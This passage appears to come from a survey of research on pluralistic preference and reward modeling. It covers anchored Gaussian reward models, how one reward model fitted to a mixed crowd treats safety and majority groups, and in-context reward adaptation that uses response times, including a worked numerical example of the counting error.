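Fang and colleagues trained their model on vote shares from four datasets with several annotators per pair: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. It predicted preferences better than the alternatives they tested, and the language models tuned with it also did better. An earlier Gaussian model without anchors had only matched Bradley–Terry. But the anchors came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. An existing reward model gives a response the same score every time, so the resulting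 standard deviations may partly measure how hard that model's scores are to predict, as well as how much people disagree.

A distribution of scores still does not identify who holds which opinion. Lin and Brown study crowds whose members have different preferences but share a penalty for unsafe behavior. They prove that if this penalty is large enough, one reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks every safe behavior above every unsafe one. Apart from safety, a group that supplies enough of the comparisons can decide the whole ranking. With ten possible behaviors, more than 90% is always enough. In their robot simulations, one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, and the reward model overrated that group's preferred behavior. Their alternative learns a separate skill for each kind of preference and combines the skills for a new task. It broke safety limits far less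 often than training on the task reward alone, and unequal group sizes affected it much less than they did the single reward model.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer that infers a new person's scores from a few of their choices, without retraining. They prove that predictions from choices alone stay wrong for some people, no matter how many examples the model gets. Adding response times removes this error, because people tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. In tests on simulated and human choices, response times made predictions substantially more robust for people whose preferences differed from those in the training data.

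The error has the same cause as in counting. In the simplest case, where the two responses always differ by the same amount in one feature, the network takes a person's wins minus losses, divides by the number of comparisons, and multiplies the result by a fixed number. If the person's true score gap is 1, 2 or 4, the result before multiplying is 0.46, 0.76 or 0.96. A multiplier that is right for a gap of 1 therefore gives 1.6 for a gap of 2 and 2.1 for a gap of 4. The proof covers only a network with a single simplified layer, so it does not show that choices alone are inadequate. Given enough comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit to the same person's choices would recover the gap in all three cases.
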